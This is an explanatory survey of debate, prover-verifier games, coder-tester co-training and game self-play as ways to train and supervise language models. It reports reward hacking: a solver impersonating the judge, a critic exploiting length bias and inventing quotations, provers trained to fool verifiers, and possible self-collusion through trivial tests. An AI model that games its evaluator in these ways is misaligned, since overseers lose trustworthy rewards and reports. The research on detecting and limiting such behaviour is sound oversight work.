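*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents to debate each other. Two agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn it through self-play, with one model playing both sides.

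Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks a weak point in the other side's case until the agents reach a claim the judge can assess, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

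The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar loses to an equally skilled honest opponent, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer with evidence, $H$ can check the questions in NP. With two perfect debaters, $H$ decides whether

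$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement $x_0$ and answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, so that $H$ finally accepts her answer to question $q$. With polynomially many turns, this covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe is a far larger class. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, then gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after about 20 steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

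The analogy assumes perfect play, which training may not find, and an honest debater with enough computation to work out the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original argument could require exponentially many steps from the honest debater. They design protocols in which polynomially many are enough, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially more. The assumption about the judge is harder to satisfy. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debater trained against such a judge may learn to exploit this tendency.

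Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They note that memory of past debates would not change optimal play, because players in a zero-sum game gain nothing by cooperating over time. Training on single interactions therefore loses little, in principle, when the debaters' rewards are exactly opposed.

### Training debaters on a reading task

The 2018 paper tested the game only with search algorithms that revealed pixels of handwritten digits. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate and were the first to find that this training made the judge more accurate. Each debater had the full text of a short story and defended one of two answers to a question about it, while the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave an opening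 speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, first fine-tuned on existing debates. The main training used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs instead of using PPO's updates. At each of a debater's turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and played both branches to the end. The reward $r$ of a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side. Standard DPO uses only which speech was better. This version turns the difference in reward into a target probability,

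$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ was 7. If two speeches earn 0.7 and 0.5, the target is about 0.80. Training then moves the model's own implied preference towards the target. That preference is

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)$$

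with $\beta = 0.5$, and a small extra term makes the better speech more likely.

During training, the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters received no reward for making the judge accurate. For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant, a single model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

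The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted fewer.

Rebuttal, which is central to the 2018 argument, seems to have contributed little. Averaged over checkpoints, the judge was right 68 percent of the time with one consultant, 77 percent with a debate, and 75 percent with two consultants, one for each answer, who could not see each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which gave no chance to reply, worked as well as two-turn ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the judge, who did not have the story, evidence for both answers.

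### A critic that helps the judge, or exploits it

A harder test is to give the judge the same information as the debaters, so that their only advantage is ability. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran this test on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction $r$ of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$. The judge's weights stay fixed, and training doesn't use the true answers.

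Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her outputs included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 percent on new problems compared with 72.6 percent without Bob. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

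But Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they think Bob would exploit the judge by default without a restriction like this. But the limit also prevents him from explaining a subtle error properly.

This behaviour is unsurprising because Bob is rewarded whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even when it is right. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, both agents may defend the same answer, so neither has to argue against the truth. One of Bob's prompts told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely conceded anything. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented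 quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the judge's weakness, which is better evidence that rebuttal helps than the reading experiments gave.

Even a critic with honest incentives may struggle to help. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when the reward came from the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Both results indicate that a judge can supply useful rewards for a while, but they differ on whether adding a critic reduces or increases exploitation, which probably depends heavily on the balance of the game.

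*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, using models that had not been trained to debate. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule about when a critic will help, but a developer could check both conditions before training.

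The choice of judge may be a bigger problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but AI judges showed no consistent gain. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. The human judges had more room to improve because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. But reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can easily give, so in practice models will have to provide most of them.

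### Training the verifier as well

Another remedy for an exploitable judge is to keep training it on the answers that fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles set by its prompt. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that convince it.

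Training alternates between the two models. First the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. Then PPO trains the prover against the new verifier. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the growing variety of examples carries over. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

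where $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role, and $s$ is +1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore earns the sneaky prover 0.8 and costs the helpful prover 0.8. Any solution that is less convincing than average gets −1.

Kirchner and colleagues tested legibility, or how easily a reader can check a solution, by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained only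 for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and after the first round, none of them could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute within the 8,000 steps allowed. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained exploitable until the fifth round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the provers trained against it wrote accurate but hard-to-read solutions.

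*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests the legibility tax is avoidable. It trains one model to find correct solutions and a second to translate them into a form the verifier can check, and reports stable training without the tax. Kirchner and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar split. But Kirchner and colleagues' game needs a known answer to every training problem, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

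### Replacing the judge with a hidden role

Writing a story or a summary has no single correct answer on which to train a verifier. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets round this with SpyRL, a method based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five players do the same task, such as summarising a report. Four players, the civilians, receive the whole report, and the fifth, the spy, receives a copy with 20 percent masked. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is, a question to which the training program has the correct answer.

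A correct vote earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The reward for writing depends on the votes received. If the spy gets $m_u$ votes, civilian $j$ gets $m_j$, and the civilians average $\bar{m}_c$, then

$$R_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u - \bar{m}_c), \qquad R_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar{m}_c) - \lambda(m_j - \bar{m}_c)$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two kinds of competition. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two civilians get one each. The spy receives −2.5, the two suspected civilians 0.125 each, and the other two 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, as in the board and card games that other researchers use for self-play. Training alternates between writing and voting, depending on how often the voters are right.

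SpyRL has no outside judge, but its writing reward still depends on what the voters find suspicious, because the rules can check a vote but not the quality of a summary. In 100 games for each of two tasks, GPT-4o tended to rank summaries and stories lower when they drew more votes. However, the spy gains by hiding that it lacks part of the report, and it can do this by inventing plausible details. The summarisation tests measured word overlap with a reference and GPT-4o's overall preference, neither of which reliably catches invented details.

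Ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred stories from Qwen3-4B trained with SpyRL to those from the untrained model in 80 percent of cases on one benchmark and 85 percent on another. The SpyRL model was about even with a model trained on scores from GPT-4o, winning 48.9 and 48.2 percent of comparisons, and SpyRL saved about $900 in judging costs. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on its scores.

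Full training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2 to 79.5 percent, but with frozen voters it levelled off at about 72 percent. Wang and colleagues say this is because frozen voters can't distinguish between increasingly good answers. Removing the spy gave a similar result of 71.6 percent. Not all of the skills transferred to other tasks. A model trained on the mathematics version wrote worse stories than the untrained model, winning 40.9 percent of comparisons.

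## Training a coder and a tester together: CURE

For programming problems, a computer can replace the judge by running the program and comparing its output with the right answer. The right answers usually come from unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give, and good tests take a lot of work to write. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write both the programs and the tests, using a method they call CURE.

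Writing a test can be much easier than solving the problem. In one example from the CURE paper, the task is to write a program that splits a list of numbers into three consecutive parts so that the first numbers of the parts have the smallest possible sum. The trained model picked the list 2, 3, 4, 1, which can be split in only three ways, with sums of 9, 7 and 6. It could therefore produce a valid test (input 2, 3, 4, 1 and output 6) without a method that works for lists of any length.

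### One table, two rewards

For each task, the model writes 16 solutions from one prompt and 16 tests from another. The tester's prompt contains the problem but none of the solutions. The trainer runs every solution against all the generated tests and the known tests that come with the task, and records each pass or failure in a table. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the known tests.

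The coder's reward for a solution is the number of known tests it passes. The tester's reward takes more explaining. Write $c_i = 1$ if solution $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $b_{ik} = 1$ if solution $i$ passes generated test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The reward for test $k$ is

$$R_k = -\sum_i (1-c_i)\, b_{ik} + \Big(\prod_{i:\, c_i = 1} b_{ik}\Big) \sum_i (1-c_i)$$

If every correct solution passes the test, the test earns one point for each wrong solution that fails it. If even one correct solution fails, the test loses a point for each wrong solution that passes. (The paper prints the product over all solutions, which would make it zero whenever any solution was wrong. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.) With two correct and two wrong solutions, the rewards are:

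| Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The last row is a test that no code passes, perhaps because its expected output is nonsense. It gets the same reward as a trivial test that all code passes.

The tester can learn only from tasks with both correct and incorrect solutions. If all the solutions are correct, every test earns 0. If none is correct, the table can't show whether a test is valid, and the formula would give the highest reward to tests that every solution fails, because its product over correct solutions would be empty and therefore equal 1.

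The trainer normalises rewards separately for each role, much as GRPO does for a group of answers. It updates the shared weights first for coding and then for testing. The main runs took 350 steps on 4,500 competition problems.

The generated tests play no part in the coder's reward, although the term "co-evolving" suggests that each role trains the other. The tester's reward does depend on the coder, because the tester gets a higher reward for catching the mistakes the coder actually makes. The tester can affect the coder only through the weights they share.

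Wang and colleagues also emphasise that CURE needs no reference code (a known correct program for each task). It does need reference tests, because they determine which solutions count as correct. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) use CURE to illustrate this distinction in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*.

### How many tests are enough?

The generated tests are mainly useful after training. In best-of-16 selection, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests, and the user picks the solution that passes the most tests. This works if correct solutions tend to pass more tests than wrong ones.

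Take one correct and one wrong solution. A test increases the correct solution's lead by 1 if only that solution passes, reduces it by 1 if only the wrong one passes, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct solution passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. The average change in the lead is then

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\, p_{00}$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that a test is correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Suppose 80 percent of tests are correct, and a wrong solution passes 35 percent of the correct tests and 10 percent of the incorrect ones. Then $\mu = 0.8 \times 0.65 - 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.5$.

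After $m$ independent tests, the expected lead is $m\mu$, while the random variation around it grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. If $\mu$ is positive, enough tests will therefore almost always put the correct solution ahead. The paper proves that the probability of this is at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. With $\mu = 0.5$, 100 tests guarantee a probability of at least 96 percent. Because $\mu$ is squared, halving it to 0.25 would require 400 tests for the same guarantee. The bound is conservative. For 16 tests and $\mu = 0.5$, it gives only 39 percent, whereas the standard form of the inequality behind it gives 86 percent. If $\mu$ is negative, extra tests make the wrong solution more likely to win.

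The tester's reward is an estimate of $\mu$ for a single test, multiplied by the number of wrong solutions. In the table above, the estimates are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0.

### What the training improved

Averaged over the 7B and 14B models and five benchmarks, training raised the accuracy of the tests by 37.8 percentage points, the accuracy of a single program by 5.3 and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0. The gains for each model, averaged over the benchmarks, were:

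| Base model | Tests | Single program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 42.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, with long reasoning | 26.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Qwen3-4B was already a much stronger coder than the other two models, so it may have had less to gain. But it also trained for only 50 steps, and its reward favoured shorter reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show why it improved less. Its reasoning for tests shrank to 64.8 percent of its original length.

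Test accuracy is an incomplete measure because a tester can improve it by choosing easier inputs. Wang and colleagues compared CURE's reward with a simple one that gives a test 1 if all correct solutions pass it and 0 otherwise. After training with the simple reward, wrong solutions passed 42.2 percent of correct tests and 14.7 percent of incorrect ones, compared with 36.5 and 9.1 percent after training with CURE's. These differences give CURE's reward a modest advantage. If 80 percent of tests were correct in both cases, $\mu$ would be 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with CURE's, so the simple reward would need about 28 percent more tests for the same guarantee.

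The trained tester is also useful to other coders. GPT-4o-mini's best-of-16 accuracy was 5.5 points higher on average when solutions were selected with the 4B model's tests instead of its own. The same change raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. In another experiment, after the 4B model had finished its own training, its tests supplied the rewards for training a 14B coder. The coder improved about as much as it did when trained with known tests.

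In CURE's ablation, training the coder alone didn't improve the tests and gave worse best-of-16 results. Best-of-16 selection uses the model's own tests, so this is weak evidence that learning to write tests makes a model a better coder. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) provides better evidence with CoVer, a similar single-model method that starts from the same 7B and 14B models. The 7B model averaged 33.5 percent on single programs after training only as a coder, and 35.9 percent after training in both roles. Two complete training runs differed by only 0.6 points, so the gain is probably real. CoVer's coder, like CURE's, is rewarded only on known tests, so the benefit must have come through the shared weights. It also depended on a good reward for the tester, since the average with the simple reward was 33.9 percent, hardly better than training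 only as a coder.

CoVer rewards a test for how much its results reduce uncertainty about the quality of the solutions, a quantity called mutual information. It measures quality by the share of known tests a solution passes, and it gives the reward only if better solutions tend to pass the test being scored. The tester can therefore learn even when no solution is fully correct, a case in which CURE's reward fails. For example, a test can be rewarded for separating a solution that passes six of seven known tests from one that passes two.

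CoVer scored 1.4 points higher than CURE's 7B model and 0.8 points higher than its 14B model. The scores for CURE's models match those in the original CURE paper, which used different numbers of problems from two of the benchmarks. The smaller margin in particular is therefore weak evidence that CoVer is better.

### Separate models with opposed rewards

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) uses separate models for the two roles and rewards the tester for the coder's failures. In its method, UTRL, each task comes with a reference program but no reference tests. The tester writes a set of tests, and the trainer discards any that the reference program fails. The main part of the tester's reward is the share of the coder's solutions that fail at least one of the remaining tests. If four of six solutions do, this part is 4/6, or about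 0.67. The coder's reward is the share of the remaining tests that its solution passes, so in UTRL each model's output affects the other's reward.

The tester also earns a validity reward, which is the number of valid tests divided by the number it wrote, or by 12 if it wrote fewer than 12. The UTRL project page (2026) reports that more than half of the tests were invalid without this reward, and that with the reward but without the minimum divisor of 12, the tester wrote only two or three trivial tests per task.

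To measure the quality of the tests, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each of 945 competition problems and picked the one that passed the most generated tests. The chosen program was correct 9.8 percent of the time with tests from an untrained Qwen3-4B, 13.3 percent with tests from GPT-4.1, 14.9 percent with tests from the trained Qwen3-4B, and 20.3 percent with the reference tests. The coder that trained against the tester solved 15.3 percent of the problems in one attempt, close to the 15.9 percent of a coder trained on reference tests. A coder trained on a fixed set of tests from GPT-4o stayed below 12 percent, which suggests that making the tests harder as the coder improves helps.

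UTRL also did better than CURE when both started from the same 7B model and used 4,500 problems from the same dataset. UTRL's tests led to a correct choice 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for CURE's. But UTRL had reference programs and learned to write whole sets of tests, so the difference can't be credited to the adversarial reward alone.

Progress from training the two models against each other soon stalled. After the coder trained against the first version of the tester, the part of the tester's reward for catching faulty solutions fell from 0.626 to 0.375. More training raised it to 0.447, but a third round produced no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues think a larger tester might improve for longer.

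In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further and let the tester read the program it was testing. They argue that this would be unsafe with a single model, which could collude with itself by writing trivial tests for its own programs to pass. CURE's rewards give no such incentive, because generated tests don't affect the coder's reward and a test that every program passes earns nothing. The argument applies to systems in which generated tests determine the coder's reward, but the main results don't show whether collusion would occur in them, because the tester in the single-model baseline can't see the program.

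Code-A1 keeps a "Mistake Book" for each problem, a record of tests that earlier solutions failed. If a program passes a fraction $h$ of the recorded tests and a fraction $n$ of the new ones, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{coder}} = \frac{h+n}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \frac{1}{2}v + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h-n+1}{2}$$

where $v$ is the share of new tests that are valid. Suppose all the new tests are valid and the program passes 80 percent of the recorded tests but only 40 percent of the new ones. The coder earns 0.6 and the tester 0.85. Neither model reads the Mistake Book, so it affects their rewards without giving them a memory of earlier attempts.

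Code-A1's coders did only slightly better than the alternatives. On three benchmarks, the 1.5B coder averaged 57.0 percent, compared with 56.2 for training on human-written tests and 55.9 for the single-model baseline. At 7B the three averages were 70.7, 70.4 and 70.4. When the researchers hid the program from the 1.5B tester, the coder's average fell to 55.0, below the single-model baseline. Any advantage seems to come from letting the tester read the program rather than from using separate models alone.

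The opponent in *ATGen* (2025) instead tries to write faulty programs that get past the tester. *ATGen* rewards the tester for predicting the right output and for exposing the bug, and the bugs become harder as the tester improves.

### How coder and tester can fail together

Suppose a task asks how many numbers in a list are at most 5, and a model reads this as "less than 5". Its programs and the expected outputs in its tests both leave out the fives, so the programs pass and the mistake goes undetected. A correct program would look wrong because it would fail every test whose list contains a 5. Wrong programs now pass incorrect tests very often, so $p_{00}$ is high and $\mu$ may be negative.

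CURE's reference tests catch this mistake only if at least one of them has a 5 in the list. Otherwise, the faulty programs count as correct. A generated test that includes a 5 and has the correct expected output then appears to reject correct solutions, so it can earn at most 0. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which a program for finding sets of three numbers in a list passed all the human-written tests but mishandled repeated numbers. Code-A1's tester learned to expose the bug with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. It could earn a reward for this because the trainer checked the expected output against a reference program.

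Reference programs can also be misleading. Liang and colleagues point out that if a task asks for sorted records but doesn't specify the order of ties, a test that requires one particular order may reject a correct program. In UTRL or Code-A1, the tester would earn a reward for that rejection.

The risk is greatest when there is no reference. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a coder and a tester using only the results of running the coder's programs against the tester's tests. It leaves out problems that are too easy or too hard, because their results carry little information. It also gradually raises the standard for the tester, which starts out weak. *CoSPlay* (2026) uses the same kind of results to improve programs and tests without training. It replaces tests that only a few programs pass, since those programs and tests may share an error. But if most of the programs and tests share an error,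 their agreement looks like evidence that they are right.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most" in this way, then tested whether it could correct the error through self-play. The model wrote short task descriptions, each with a program and an input. It then predicted outputs from the description and input alone, and the trainer fine-tuned it on the predictions that matched an answer key. This setup is simpler than CURE, but the answer key serves the same purpose as CURE's tests.

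When the key came from running the model's own program, the key repeated the misreading on all 431 tasks the researchers could check at the start of one run. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer at most 3 percent of the time on questions where the two readings differ. When the key came from programs by the original model, which didn't have the planted error, it did so 23 to 58 percent of the time in four runs. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the failure with the model's own programs was close to inevitable. Running a program shows what it outputs, which may not be what the task asked for.

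Training with a correct key did not always remove an error. Another planted error made the model count positions from zero, so it read "the second smallest" as the third smallest on almost every attempt. The trainer used only tasks on which some, but not all, of eight predictions matched the key, so it discarded nearly every task that could have corrected the error. GRPO has the same limitation when every answer in a group is wrong. In one six-round run the error barely changed, although in another it began to disappear after a slow start.

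Fixing the "at most" error also created a new one. When the limit was not in the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it, doing so in 18 to 38 percent of samples after three rounds. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks it wrote covered this case, perhaps because the examples used to plant the error always had the limit in the list. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the model to write tasks with the limit missing, none of the 2,061 they could check met that condition, compared with 27 percent of the original model's checkable tasks.

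## Self-play on zero-sum games: SPIRAL and MARSHAL

The rules of a board game determine who won, so scoring it requires no answer key or unit tests. It also requires no judge, unlike debate, which is another zero-sum game. A model that plays against itself can therefore produce as much reliably scored training data as its developers can afford. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on three simple games. The models became better at mathematics and science questions, although the training contained none.

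### One model in both seats

The games are Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker is played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and must decide whether to bet, check, call or fold without knowing the other's card. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade five resources that they value differently, and each tries to increase the value of its own holdings.

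One set of weights plays both sides. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The only reward comes when the game ends. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The trainer uses REINFORCE and applies a player's result to every message that player wrote, including messages with good moves in a lost game. Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each and took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs for a 4-billion-parameter model.

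### A separate baseline for each role

Moving first is an advantage in Tic-Tac-Toe, so a win says less about the quality of the first player's moves than about the second's. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each game and role, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. When a game $\tau$ of type $G$ ends with result $R_p(\tau)$ for player $p$, the trainer computes

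$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the baseline is a moving average that depends mostly on the last few dozen games. Updating the baseline before subtracting it only multiplies every advantage by 0.95, and the example below leaves out this factor.

Suppose the first player wins 60 percent of games and loses the other 40 percent. Its average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the second player's is −0.2. The advantages are then:

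| Result | One baseline for both players | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.8 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.2 |
| Second player wins | +1 | +1.2 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.8 |

Sharing one baseline between both players has no effect in a zero-sum game, because their results always add up to zero and so their average is zero. With separate baselines, each player's advantages average zero, and the second player gets more credit for winning than the first player does.

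Liu and colleagues found that training failed without these baselines. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving little more than a bare move such as "bet", and its average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35 to 12 percent. They date this "thinking collapse" inconsistently, placing it within 100 policy updates in one part of the paper and after 200 steps in others. They put the fall in mathematics scores at around step 150. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the scores kept rising.

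The researchers say the baselines help by reducing noise in the updates, but this is puzzling because the reduction seems small. The noise depends roughly on the average squared advantage, which in the example is 1 with a single baseline and 0.96 with separate ones, a reduction of 4 percent. In the real runs, the first player won 62.4 percent of self-play games by the end, which would give a reduction of about 6 percent. The 62.4 percent is an average across games, so the first player's edge may be much larger in one of them. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment with three random seeds but report no repeats of this comparison, so it is hard to know how reliably the baselines prevent collapse.

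### Transfer to reasoning benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B. The average scores were:

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation of expert games | Self-play | Gain from self-play |
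|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the result was stable across the three seeds (44.5 ± 0.5 for self-play and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation). Doubling the number of expert games didn't help imitation. The self-play model also did better on harder versions of the games, such as Tic-Tac-Toe on a five-by-five board. It averaged 36.1 percent on three such versions, compared with 18.4 percent for the imitation model and 11.0 percent before training.

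Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits of reasoning that are useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions. The third pattern was spotting regularities. In one poker transcript, for example, the model used its opponent's bets from earlier rounds of the same game.

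The paper treats these pairs of figures as rates of transfer, but they only measure how common each pattern is in each kind of text, and a model trained on mathematics would also work through cases. In the paper's main example of improvement, the model has to round three ages to the nearest power of ten. The fully trained model answers "20 minutes" and "400000 years" for two of them, neither of which is a power of ten, yet the paper marks every case as correct.

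The claim that each game teaches a different skill has a similar problem. Models that had each been trained on a single game played one another at Pig Dice, a game of risk. The poker model won 91.7 percent of its games and the negotiation model won 1.1 percent. But against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the Tic-Tac-Toe, poker and negotiation models each won between 97 and 99 percent of their Pig Dice games. On this evidence, the three models hardly differ in skill at Pig Dice, and their results against one another may depend on some quirk of how they play each other.

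### Improving opponents and fixed ones

Self-play might help because the opponent improves along with the learner. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against different opponents. Self-play raised its benchmark average from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left it at 33.4, and training against Mistral-Small-3 lowered it to 29.6. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random.

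SPIRAL concludes that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits. It cites the model's win rate against Gemini, which rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, while the self-play model's win rate against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed at 51 or 52 percent. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent, and the self-play model's win rate against a Gemini opponent rose from 12.5 to 67.4 percent. The benchmark scores are better evidence that something went wrong in training against the fixed opponent.

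Part of the problem may have been a lack of useful rewards early on. If a model loses every game, its baseline falls towards −1, its advantages shrink to zero and it learns almost nothing, just as a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. In self-play, every game that isn't a draw has a winner whose moves the trainer can reinforce.

### New ability or existing ability

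Self-play improves the three base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, far more than the two models that developers had already tuned. It may therefore be drawing out ability that the base models already had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys the debate over whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this and describes it as unresolved.

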